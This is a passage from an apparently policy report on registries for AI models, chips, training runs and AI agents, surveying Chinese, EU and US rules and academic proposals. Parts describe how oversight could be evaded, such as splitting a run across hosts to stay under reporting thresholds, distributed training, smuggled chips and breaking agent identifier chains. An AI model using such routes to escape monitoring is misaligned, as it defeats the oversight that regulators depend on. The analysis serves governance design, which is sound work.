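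Since January 2023, similar rules have covered services that generate text, voices, images or virtual characters. Both the company that offers the service and the one that supplies its technology must file. If Lab supplied a model to a Chinese video app, Lab might have to file even though it never dealt with the app's users.

The algorithm filing contains the provider's name, the field where it uses the algorithm, and a self-assessment. The provider has ten days after launch to submit it, according to Convergence Analysis (2024), the research organisation that published the McKernon report. Because the service may already be running by then, the filing is registration in the ordinary sense.

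Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that generative AI providers file the algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and make a second filing, for the service, with its provincial office. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* calls the second filing more thorough and says officials require it only for some generative products.

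Officials can use a national safety standard for this filing. The standard, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated, is mainly for services that can shape public opinion and supports filing, testing and evaluation. Hadfield describes a 2024 draft under which a model had to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard list "correctly". She calls this the licensing of AI models, which seems right because a filing that depends on passing a test is a licence in practice, even though the Chinese term, *bei'an*, means putting something on record.

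A company that builds an application on somebody else's filed model usually has the lighter duty of registering the application with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC's latest figures, in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), are 1,245 generative AI services filed and 955 applications registered by 31 October 2026. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

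The lists include foreign products and software that runs on a phone. In July 2026, the Beijing internet regulator's news account, 网信北京, published *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告*, which announced filings for seven on-device services, including Apple Intelligence. The Apple entry describes a service, which may use several models.

China also has a limited version of the buyer's check. Applications must display the name of the model they use and its filing number, or their own registration number, in a prominent place or on the product page. During a 2026 government campaign that targeted unfiled models among other abuses, Huawei's app store added a special check for generative AI filings, as etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品* reports. An app store can check once, when a developer submits an app, which is much simpler than checking every call, but it can't easily notice if the developer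 later switches models.

China's experience suggests that a government can handle thousands of entries and that large platforms will help enforce a registration rule. It is less encouraging for anyone who wants a registry without standards, because the Chinese system is, according to Convergence Analysis, mainly a tool for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social aims. But the government wanted to control content from the start, so the Chinese case doesn't show that a registry founded to collect information would turn into a licensing system.

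### The European Union's database and notifications

The EU's AI Act creates a database of high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by their use. These include AI for hiring, grading students, judging creditworthiness and deciding asylum claims. Under Article 49, the company that provides such a system must register itself and the system before putting it on the market. Public bodies that use one must also register that use.

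A company that sells software for sorting job applications would therefore have to register it. A city council that used the software would also have to register, but a supermarket would not. Article 71 makes the European Commission responsible for the database, most of which the public will be able to search. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section, while systems for critical infrastructure go on national registers.

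McKernon and colleagues describe the database as mainly a contact directory. Its entries also include a system's purpose and whether it is still on the market, but most of the safety rules are in other parts of the Act. A provider must complete a separate assessment of a high-risk system before selling it, so registration does not count as approval.

Few entries are likely soon. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval.

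A separate rule covers the most powerful models. In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues criticised a draft of the Act that would have put details of such models in a public database. Under Article 52 of the final version, a provider must instead notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument.

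The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but without revealing companies' trade secrets. Of the existing systems, this is the closest to Hadfield's proposal, because it lists models and providers report to officials in confidence. It differs in giving providers of listed models further duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. The Act also has no general rule requiring businesses to check whether a model is listed before using it.

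The United States briefly had something similar. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including who owned the weights and how they were protected. In September 2024, McKernon and colleagues thought no model had yet reached that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

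In each of these systems, the duties fall on companies or public bodies:

| Register | Entry | Duty-bearer | Is approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, algorithm filing | An algorithm | Service provider; also the technology supplier for generated content | No, the provider can file after launch |
| China, generative AI filing | A service | Service provider | Yes, in practice |
| China, application registration | An application that uses a filed model | Application provider | A lighter procedure, but the model must already be filed |
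| EU, high-risk database | A system, or a public body's use of it | Provider; public body | Not to register, but a separate assessment comes first |
| EU, systemic-risk notification | A model | Model provider | No, but further duties follow |

### Frequent and silent updates

Developers often change a model without changing its name, so McKernon and colleagues propose grouping versions into families. A developer would submit a full new entry only when a version exceeded the most capable one in its family by a set margin, such as 20 percent, in size, compute, data or a dangerous capability. For smaller updates, it would report only the version's name. Eventually, it would have to start a new family even if the model had grown little.

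A registry should compare each version of a model with the last version the developer fully described. Suppose a lab registers a model trained with 2×10^26 operations, then releases four updates that each add 15 percent to the previous total. The fourth has used about 3.5×10^26 operations, 75 percent more than the original. If the rule compares each version only with the one before, the lab never has to file a full new entry. Under a comparison with the last fully described version, the second update is already over the limit.

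Neither method would reliably catch the model that recommended hitmen, because fine-tuning may add very little compute. Testing its behaviour might catch it, but McKernon and colleagues admit that no reliable tests of this kind exist.

The Chinese figures suggest that updates are a problem in practice too. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded 133 new services but only one change to an existing filing. More than 1,100 services were already on the list, and very likely more than one provider changed its model in those two months, so most updates probably don't count as changes to the filing.

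A check at each call would at least expose these updates. Any change to the weights would produce a new hash, and the check would fail until Lab added that hash to the registry. Lab could do this automatically in seconds and submit a full description only for larger changes. Officials would then know how often the model had changed, even if they didn't yet know what had changed.

### Systems made of many models

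A single AI service may use several models, sending easy questions to a small, cheap one and difficult questions to a large one. Hadfield warns that a tester who uses the service through an API can't tell which model received a given question, or whether the developer changed the model after the test. Test results in the registry might therefore describe a model that many customers never use.

For the insurer's check to work, Lab would have to identify every registered model that contributed to an answer. If Lab's service used five models and only the largest was above the threshold, the check could confirm only that one. If officials suspended it, Lab might move the work to the other four. This could be a sensible way to keep customers' businesses running, or a way to evade the suspension if the smaller models had the same fault.

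Registering the service, as China does, fits this arrangement better because the entry can cover the whole product. But a fault in a widely used model may affect hundreds of services, so officials also need to know which services use it. China's requirement to name the underlying model helps officials identify them. This is somewhat like the American rules for medical devices, which let officials start from either a factory or a product.

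### Models that stay inside the firm

McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before a developer releases a model to the public. They reason that an earlier entry would be unreliable, since the developer can't yet report the final compute or test results, and that many experimental models are never released. They accept that a model could do harm before release if someone stole it or the developer lost control of it during testing. In the long run, they want officials to have information about models in development, as they do about new drugs before clinical trials begin.

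The most serious gap in the proposal is that a company, such as a newcomer with no revenue, could keep its best model to itself and never register it. The buyer's duty to check registration would not help, because the model would have no buyer. Even if the law required registration, officials would have to rely on fines, inspections or whistleblowers to enforce it.

An earlier deadline would close part of the gap. The Biden order covered planned and ongoing training, and the EU's two-week period can begin before a model is finished. But the AI Act mainly governs models on the European market, and it is less clear how far it applies to models a company keeps for its own use.

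Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads published weights and runs them only for its own purposes should have to check the registration. She says the answer depends on the risks of those models. The business could at least look the model up, since its developer had released it. When a developer keeps a model to itself, officials may have no entry to look up, and they might first learn of the model from New York's quarterly summaries of internal risk.

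## The case for registering chips and training runs

A developer can keep a model off the market, and so out of most model registries, but it can't train a large one without thousands of chips, which someone has to make, house and power. Advocates of registering compute want officials to track this activity so they can find large AI projects while the models are still in training, or even earlier.

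Some proposals would register chips, training runs and **clusters**, which are groups of chips on one fast network, usually in a single data centre. A registry of chips could show officials that a company, Host, owns 60,000 of them. A registry of clusters could show that most of these chips form one network in a building in Texas. To learn that a developer, Lab, is using the network to train a model, officials would need a registry of training runs.

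### Why advocates start with hardware

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry and 18 other researchers argue that chips are easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models. Large clusters are hard to hide because they need cooling and a lot of power, and the buildings that house them can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars. The researchers cite an estimate that there were only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023.

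Chips are also easy to count, and their speed is known. A chip's holder can disconnect an unwanted user, and two people can't use the same computing power at once. Neither is true of a published algorithm, because anyone can copy it and it can't be taken back.

Very few companies make advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues report that Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the chips most developers use to train AI. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

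These market shares are several years old, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the supply chain could change. An American registry would also have trouble covering chips that Chinese companies design and manufacture at home.

The case for regulating training, and not only use, is that training takes far more chips than running a finished model and happens first. A copy of a finished model can run on relatively few chips, so officials would struggle to find every copy, especially after a theft or a public release.

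The research organisation Epoch AI already keeps an open database that estimates who owns these chips. But finding a data centre does not reveal which models are inside. Sastry and colleagues concede that officials would need the data centre's owner to monitor customers' activity and to separate AI work from everything else.

### A serial number for every chip

Convergence Analysis, in a report written before the 2024 American election, expected a chip registry to require manufacturers to register the chips they make and later holders to report each transfer. The requirement for manufacturers would be fairly easy to enforce because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips.

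A 2023 article in Asterisk magazine, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, describes what a chip registry might contain. Manufacturers already put a unique number on each advanced chip, and the number is relatively hard to remove. The registry would list each number with the chip's owner, update the owner after every sale, and record when a chip breaks or goes out of use.

A registry that recorded only sales would miss many chips. Most chip designers other than Nvidia and AMD keep their chips and sell customers access to them through the cloud, according to Convergence Analysis. Those chips are never sold, so the registry must include them from the day they leave the factory.

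The second part is harder to enforce abroad. A reseller in Singapore might sell 500 chips to a data centre in Malaysia, and neither company would be American. The United States already claims authority over some foreign products made with American technology, under its Foreign Direct Product Rule. Convergence Analysis thinks Washington would have to expand this rule drastically and threaten to cut off companies that don't report. It expects allies to object to American surveillance of their trade. It also warns that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that would keep the registry, is badly short of money.

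Sastry and colleagues propose a more international chip registry, with regular audits. Flaherty writes in *Call to tag and track high end AI chips* that chip producers, sellers and resellers would report all transfers. Governments would then know how much computing power each country and company holds. The researchers call their proposals exploratory.

### Registering a run before it begins

A chip registry would not show whether a company with 60,000 chips was training one enormous model or doing a thousand small jobs. The Asterisk proposal therefore adds a second registry, in which anyone with a large number of chips would register a training run in advance. Either the developer or the data centre could register the run, or both could do so as a check on each other. The developer would describe the model it planned to train, its safety measures, how the previous version had performed in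 tests, and which tests it would run on the new one.

Officials would also need some way to check that the description was true without taking the developer's secrets. Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed a method in 2023. It works roughly like this:

1. During training, each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of the data and settings that it used.
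3. Inspectors pick some chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. They repeat a short piece of the training from the developer's record and see whether it produces the same fingerprints.

Random inspection is effective only if inspectors have a complete list of chips, because a chip missing from the list can't be picked. This is one of the best reasons for a chip registry. Suppose an undeclared run is using one in ten of a country's chips. If inspectors check 30 at random, the chance that they miss the run is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. If the run is using one chip in a hundred, they need to check about 300 for similar odds.

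The method is still a research proposal. The Asterisk article warns that parts of the technology don't exist yet, and that the checks might be expensive or leak trade secrets. It suggests starting more simply, by having data centres report runs above a certain size and confirm who their customers are.

### Checking who rents the chips

In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud providers carry out know-your-customer checks, like those banks use against money laundering, on customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. Providers would verify each customer's identity, keep records and report large or worrying cases to the government. One of their concerns was that export controls stopped some foreign companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them.

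Some data centre operators own no AI chips and instead rent space, power and cooling to tenants that bring their own servers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* advises these landlords to find out which chips are in the building, who owns them, who uses them and what for. A landlord is likely to know less about this than a cloud provider that runs the machines itself.

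The table gives the main duties under each kind of registry.

| Party | Registry of chips | Registry of clusters | Registry of training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Registers each chip and its first buyer | None | None, unless chips must record their own use |
| Reseller | Reports each sale | None | None |
| Chip owner | Reports sales, losses and scrapped chips | Reports the cluster's location and computing power | Reports large runs on its chips |
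| Cloud provider | The chip owner's duties, if it owns the chips | The chip owner's duties, if it owns the cluster | Checks customers' identities and reports large rentals |
| Tenant or cloud customer | None, unless it brings its own chips | None, unless it brings its own cluster | Registers the run and describes the model |

### Lab's run, split over four hosts

Lab would need about 57,900 chips to complete its run of 2×10^26 FLOP in 100 days. This assumes each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, at the precision developers often use for training. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.5×10^21 operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

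If Lab rents all 57,900 chips from Host, Host knows who is paying, how many chips they are using and for how long. It can also measure the electricity the chips consume and the data passing between them. If the chips work at a steady rate for 100 days, Host may reasonably guess that Lab is training a large model. But without inspecting the computation, Host can't tell what the model is for, what data Lab is using or whether the model is dangerous.

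Host can't measure Lab's useful operations precisely either, but it can calculate a maximum by assuming every chip ran at top speed. That maximum is about 4.9×10^26 operations, well over twice the true figure.

Now suppose Lab splits the run across four hosts. Each supplies about 14,500 chips, on which Lab performs 5×10^25 useful operations, half of New York's threshold. If a host had to report only rentals in which the customer actually performed more than 10^26 operations, none of the four would file a report, although the whole run is twice the threshold.

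A rule could instead count the maximum number of operations each host's chips could have performed. At top speed that is 1.24×10^26 per host, so all four would have to report. But Lab could add a fifth host, which would lower the maximum to 9.9×10^25 each, just below the 10^26 threshold. If the threshold were 10^25, Lab would need 50 hosts to avoid being reported, which is much less practical. However, hosts would also have to report many more customers who are doing nothing of interest.

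Even with reports from all four hosts, officials would know only that Lab had rented about 58,000 chips. They couldn't tell whether Lab was training one model, training four unrelated models or answering questions from millions of customers. Lab would have to tell them that the chips were being used for a single training run. Its report would also give them the total number of chips if one of the hosts were in a country that didn't share its records.

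Chip owners and developers both need to report. If only developers reported, one could leave out a training run, and officials would have nothing to compare its filings with. Companies that rent out chips would also have to check who owns their customers, or a developer could rent from each of them through a different subsidiary.

### The American record

The United States came closest to this arrangement under President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required reports from developers and also required anyone with a large enough computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, a cluster qualified if its chips were in one data centre, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and had a combined theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second.

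Lab's 57,900 H100s would have a top speed of about 5.7×10^19 operations per second. That is below the reporting threshold for clusters, so Host would not have had to report the cluster, though Lab would have had to report the run. But H100s can work about twice as fast with less precise numbers, and at that speed the cluster would be over the threshold. The order did not specify which precision to use.

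In January 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who might train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. In September it proposed requiring developers and cluster owners to report quarterly. It had finalised neither rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Since then, American policy on chips has focused on keeping them from China. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published days before Trump took office, would have required licences to export chips to much of the world. The government never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

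The replacement rule covers "remote access". A data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if it uses controlled chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A chip seller also needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to such a data centre. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

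The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores 15,832, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of them exceed the threshold. At the speed in Lab's example, 758 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. If Lab were Chinese, it would have to split its run over at least 77 hosts to keep each below the threshold.

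Even then, the rule adds together data centres that are digitally linked and share work "as a unified whole", according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A run split over 77 hosts might well meet this description, but a host would have to know about the others to tell.

The rule contains an unusually strong know-your-customer duty. A chip seller must get a foreign data centre to share its checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses, the law presumes the seller knows about a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale. If a data centre starts providing the restricted service after the sale with chips it already has, the owner or operator must get permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

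The US government now requires a licence for advanced chips going to five countries where it sees a higher risk of smuggling (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), regardless of how the chips will be used. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports listing the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and the quantity. These reports are the nearest thing in American law to a chip registry. According to the National Law Review summary, they don't have to include serial numbers, so an inspector could count the chips but might not be able to tell whether they were the ones reported.

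The rule is a poor substitute for the Biden order as a way to learn about AI development in general. National Law Review points out that the rule does not apply to data centres in the United States. If Host's data centre is in Texas, neither Host nor Lab has to report anything under it, however large the run.

Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had also supported a separate bill that would give it this authority, but Congress has not passed the bill.

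Congress may soon settle part of the question. Eastland reported in early December 2026 (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*) that congressional leaders had agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act includes provisions on remote access and would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The government currently licenses sales of the less advanced H200 to China case by case. Neither act was law at the time of the report.

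The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify where exported chips are. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave the department up to a year and let it choose among methods such as on-site audits and electronic location checks. The act would not create a general chip registry, and it would not cover chips that stay in the United States.

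### A treaty with a limit of 16 chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that wants to halt development of superintelligent AI, published a much stricter proposal in November 2025. Its draft treaty would require countries to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it in a facility that inspectors could monitor. At the speed in Lab's example, 16 chips would take almost 500 years to perform 10^26 operations.

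The limit is so low because the institute wants to prevent dangerous training, not just learn about it. It worries that better methods will let developers do more with fewer chips, and that many small clusters could add up to a large one. Sixteen H100s would have cost roughly $160,000 to $640,000 at the prices in the Asterisk article, so the treaty would affect universities and ordinary businesses as well as AI developers. The treaty also depends on cooperation between the United States and China, which are currently competing with each other.

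### Smuggled chips

A registry is of limited use if large numbers of chips can disappear. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s and in one place, they would be enough for two runs like Lab's at the same time. The range is wide because nobody has a list of where the chips should be.

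Court cases and investigations suggest that the trade in smuggled AI chips is large. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. An earlier indictment concerned a route through Thailand and Malaysia. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a senator's office cited reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each.

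With a chip registry, an inspector could visit the last registered owner and ask to see the chips with particular serial numbers. If any were missing, the owner would have to explain why. This would make it risky for an established company to resell chips quietly. The registry would be less effective against a shell company that bought chips, resold them and closed, which is also a problem on the American aircraft register.

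Convergence Analysis predicts that a globally enforced registry would probably reduce smuggling immediately. This is plausible, but no country has tried one. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious and warn of a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

Inspectors would also have to arrive without much warning. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, points out that the Chip Security Act's "periodic" audits could give a company time to move incriminating equipment.

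Electronic location checks could help officials track chips between inspections. A trusted server sends a chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen could not reply to a server in Singapore that quickly, whatever its owner did to the software. The chip also has to prove its identity with a secret key, or another chip could reply in its place. If a chip never replies, officials know only that something may be wrong.

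In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

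Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software collects server data and uses signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

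Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement. Two runs like Lab's would need more chips than that, and the figure doesn't show how well the software detects smuggling. Nvidia had not said what would happen to a neocloud that refused, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A company that sells chips also has an obvious incentive not to investigate its customers too closely.

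### Chips already sold

A registry that starts with new chips will omit those already sold. Officials could ask owners to declare them, using the manufacturers' sales records to find the first buyers. The records will be less helpful for chips that have been resold several times, and anyone who has bought smuggled chips will not declare them.

This gap should shrink faster for chips than for guns or aircraft, because AI chips become obsolete quickly and companies are buying so many new ones. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year, the chips sold before the registry opened would account for at most an eighth of it after three years. They would still matter for a threshold as low as the treaty's 16 H100s, but much less for finding runs like Lab's, unless the same owner held all the unregistered chips.

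The Chip Security Act has a similar gap. In the committee's version, the security requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so a chip already in a foreign data centre would not need a location check unless it moved or changed hands. Malaysia plans to address the problem through the data centres themselves. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

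### Training across many sites

The argument for registering clusters assumes that a large run needs many chips close together. Normally the chips must exchange updates after every small step of training, and long distances slow this down. When the Asterisk article appeared in 2023, nobody could train a leading model on scattered hardware. It calculated that matching the compute behind GPT-3, a 2020 model, would take about 10,000 laptops working for a month, and that the laptops alone would cost $24 million.

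Researchers have since found ways to train models with less communication between chips. In late 2023, Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps and then combine their results. In November 2024, Prime Intellect finished training a model with 10 billion weights on computers in several countries. That run used about 6×10^22 operations, so Lab's run would be more than 3,000 times as large. This example is two years old, and the gap has probably narrowed.

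Distributed training is a bigger problem for a registry of clusters than for a registry of chips. If a lab spreads a training run over 100 sites with 579 chips each, no site may be large enough to register as a cluster. The chips would still have serial numbers and owners, and the lab would still have to register the run. Officials would have more trouble if the run used equipment that no registry covers, such as volunteers' gaming computers, but organising hundreds of thousands of volunteers in secret would be difficult.

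### The privacy of cloud customers

Cloud customers have good reasons not to want their provider to examine their work. A hospital may be processing patients' records, and a developer may be testing an idea it wants to keep from rivals. Sastry and colleagues recognise that monitoring data centre use raises privacy concerns.

Know-your-customer checks are less intrusive because a provider can do them mostly with information it already needs for billing. They also need not affect many people, since very few customers rent 14,500 chips for 100 days. A rule for rentals of that size would not cover a student who rents eight chips for a weekend. Lowering the threshold would make the conflict worse, but split runs are a reason to lower it.

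Privacy also depends on who receives the information. Under the remote-access rule, a chip seller has to collect details of a foreign data centre's customers, and Fleet Intelligence sends data from the servers to Nvidia's cloud service. A customer might accept telling a government office about a large training run but object to telling a chip company, which may also supply its competitors. Hosts could instead report directly to the government in confidence, as Hadfield proposes for developers. The chip seller would then need to know only that the host had reported.

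## The case for registering AI agents

Registers of chips and training runs help officials find a model while a developer is building it, but they don't help the furniture supplier in the example of Lab, Host, Buyer and Operator, who took an order from an AI agent and is still waiting for her money.

A registry could treat that agent in two ways, and the choice determines whom she sues. In the first, the entry describes the agent and names a person or company that answers for it, so she sues Operator. In the second, the agent is a legal person with its own assets, so she sues the agent. Hadfield wants the first if agents become common, and is open to the second.

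### An agent with a named person behind it

Hadfield calls it glib to say that the user who instructed an AI agent is responsible for what it does, because a stranger who deals with the agent may have no way of finding that user. The problem was small in mid-2025, when OpenAI's web-browsing agent could not buy groceries until the user typed in a name and card details. But developers want agents that work for days without such help.

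Hadfield borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who proposed testing an agent by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. To succeed, the agent might have to sign contracts with factories and warehouses, buy insurance and hire people, and any of these parties could end up with a claim against someone.

Hadfield would copy the rule for companies and require a named party to accept court papers for each agent. She would let legislators decide whether the user or the developer of the underlying model should be liable, but the public record must connect the agent to whichever party they choose. A private register, such as one run by a payment company, could bind only its members and would not help a passer-by whom the agent had harmed.

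*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for two levels of registration. The basic level gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard level also records its function, the company responsible for it, the data it may use and how much autonomy it has. In return, the company gets some legal protection, which is meant to encourage registration.

### From issue to revocation

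An entry in a register is useless to the supplier unless she can connect it to the order in front of her. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and his co-authors have worked on this connection in two papers, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Hadfield is a co-author of the second. Their identifiers apply to an **instance**, which is roughly one running copy of an agent, working for one user and with its own history. Applied to the furniture order, and with Hadfield's public register added, the system might work like this:

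1. Buyer, which runs the agents for its customers, checks who Operator is. It gives each agent an identifier with one part for the system and another for the instance, and keeps a record that links the identifier to Operator.
2. When the agent orders the furniture, Buyer's software attaches the identifier to the order and signs both digitally.
3. The supplier's software checks the signature. It then looks in the register to see whether the identifier is valid and who accepts legal papers for the agent.
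4. If the agent starts to misbehave, the supplier reports the identifier to Buyer, which can shut the agent down. Officials can also revoke the registration, after which other businesses should refuse to deal with it.

The 2024 paper lists three ways to cheat. Someone could alter an identifier on its way to the supplier, invent one, or copy a genuine one onto a different agent's order. Ordinary web encryption protects against the first, and a digital signature protects against the second. To protect against the third, Buyer has to sign the order together with the identifier, because a signature on the identifier alone could be copied along with it.

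None of this helps if Buyer is careless or dishonest. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Benjamin Edelman found in a 2009 study that sites certified by TRUSTe were less trustworthy than sites that weren't, presumably because the worst sites had the most to gain from certification.

Revoking an agent's registration stops it only if other businesses check the registry. Today a website can cancel an agent's access, but the agent can move on to another website whose operator doesn't know about the block. Hadfield would therefore require anyone who deals with an agent to check its registration, as she would for buyers of models. This duty is harder to meet for agents, because a company that buys a model knows it is buying one, while the furniture supplier may think her customer is human. The 2024 paper suggests limiting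 how much unidentified software can do on a website, and requiring identifiers only where agents can do serious harm, such as in large payments or telephone calls to strangers. For now, it recommends only limited experiments.

One reason for this caution is privacy, since an identifier that an agent shows to every shop could be used to track its owner across the internet, as cookies are. The 2025 paper suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and release it when there was good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The supplier might need only Operator's address for legal papers until she sued.

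### Copies that last ten minutes

An operator's agent might start 20 copies of itself to compare prices and shut them down ten minutes later. If the operator ran 200 such agents a day, it would create about 1.5 million instances a year. No government office would want to process that many entries, and most would describe instances that no longer existed.

A register could avoid this by listing only Operator, or one long-lived agent, and letting Buyer issue the identifiers for copies. Chan and colleagues suggest rules for doing so:

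| Event | Identifier |
|---|---|
| A user starts a new session | A new one |
| A user reopens a saved session | The old one |
| A user continues a session in two different directions | A new one for each branch, linked to the original |
| A user combines several agents into one | A new one, linked to each part |
| A user fine-tunes the underlying model | A new system identifier, linked to the old one |

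The links matter most when an agent delegates. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates sub-agents at several companies to make them. The telephone company records each caller's identifier, so police can follow the links from a sub-agent to the original agent and then to the user. They can do this long after the sub-agents have gone, if the companies kept their records.

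The paper claims only a modest benefit. Police could also trace the calls through internet addresses, so identifiers might only save time. A careful criminal could break the chain by pasting the history of one session into a new one, or by using a company that issues no identifiers. Someone who runs downloaded weights at home has no company to issue one. The paper suggests an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites, but Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address. An equally easy service would probably collect little information about who was behind an agent.

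Criminals could also steal or borrow identifiers. An innocent user might then have to explain why an agent using his identifier had emptied someone's bank account. According to the paper, investigators should not treat an identifier as conclusive, just as a number plate does not prove who was driving.

### Laws, standards and bills

The laws now in force mostly require that people be told they are dealing with a machine, but not whose machine it is. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is one example. California prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The furniture supplier could receive a lawful notice that her customer was an AI agent and be no closer to finding Operator.

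The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on an American standard in February 2026, when it launched an initiative on AI agents. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that NIST asked for comments by early April on a paper about how agents should prove their identity and their authority to act.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would turn this into a duty for NIST. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Democratic and a Republican member of the House, announced the bill in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. NIST would have a year from the bill's enactment to publish standards, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). As Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) explains, they would cover how an organisation can:

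- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on its systems;
- verify who built and who operates each agent, without relying on a vendor's word;
- monitor agents as they work, and notice when one exceeds its limits;
- refuse or withdraw an agent's access at any time.

Axios adds that the standards would include tamper-proof logs of what agents do. All of this would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. It is unclear whether the bill has been formally introduced. Gottheimer's office says he and Lawler introduced it on 9 September, while WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* lists it among bills that their sponsors had announced but not formally introduced.

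Under the bill, each organisation would keep a private list of the agents on its own network. These lists would not be a register in the sense used here, since the furniture supplier could not search Operator's list. But common standards for proving an agent's identity would make a public register much easier to build later. Infoblox, a network-security company that supports the bill, wants the standards to be based on the domain name system, which computers already use to look up internet addresses.

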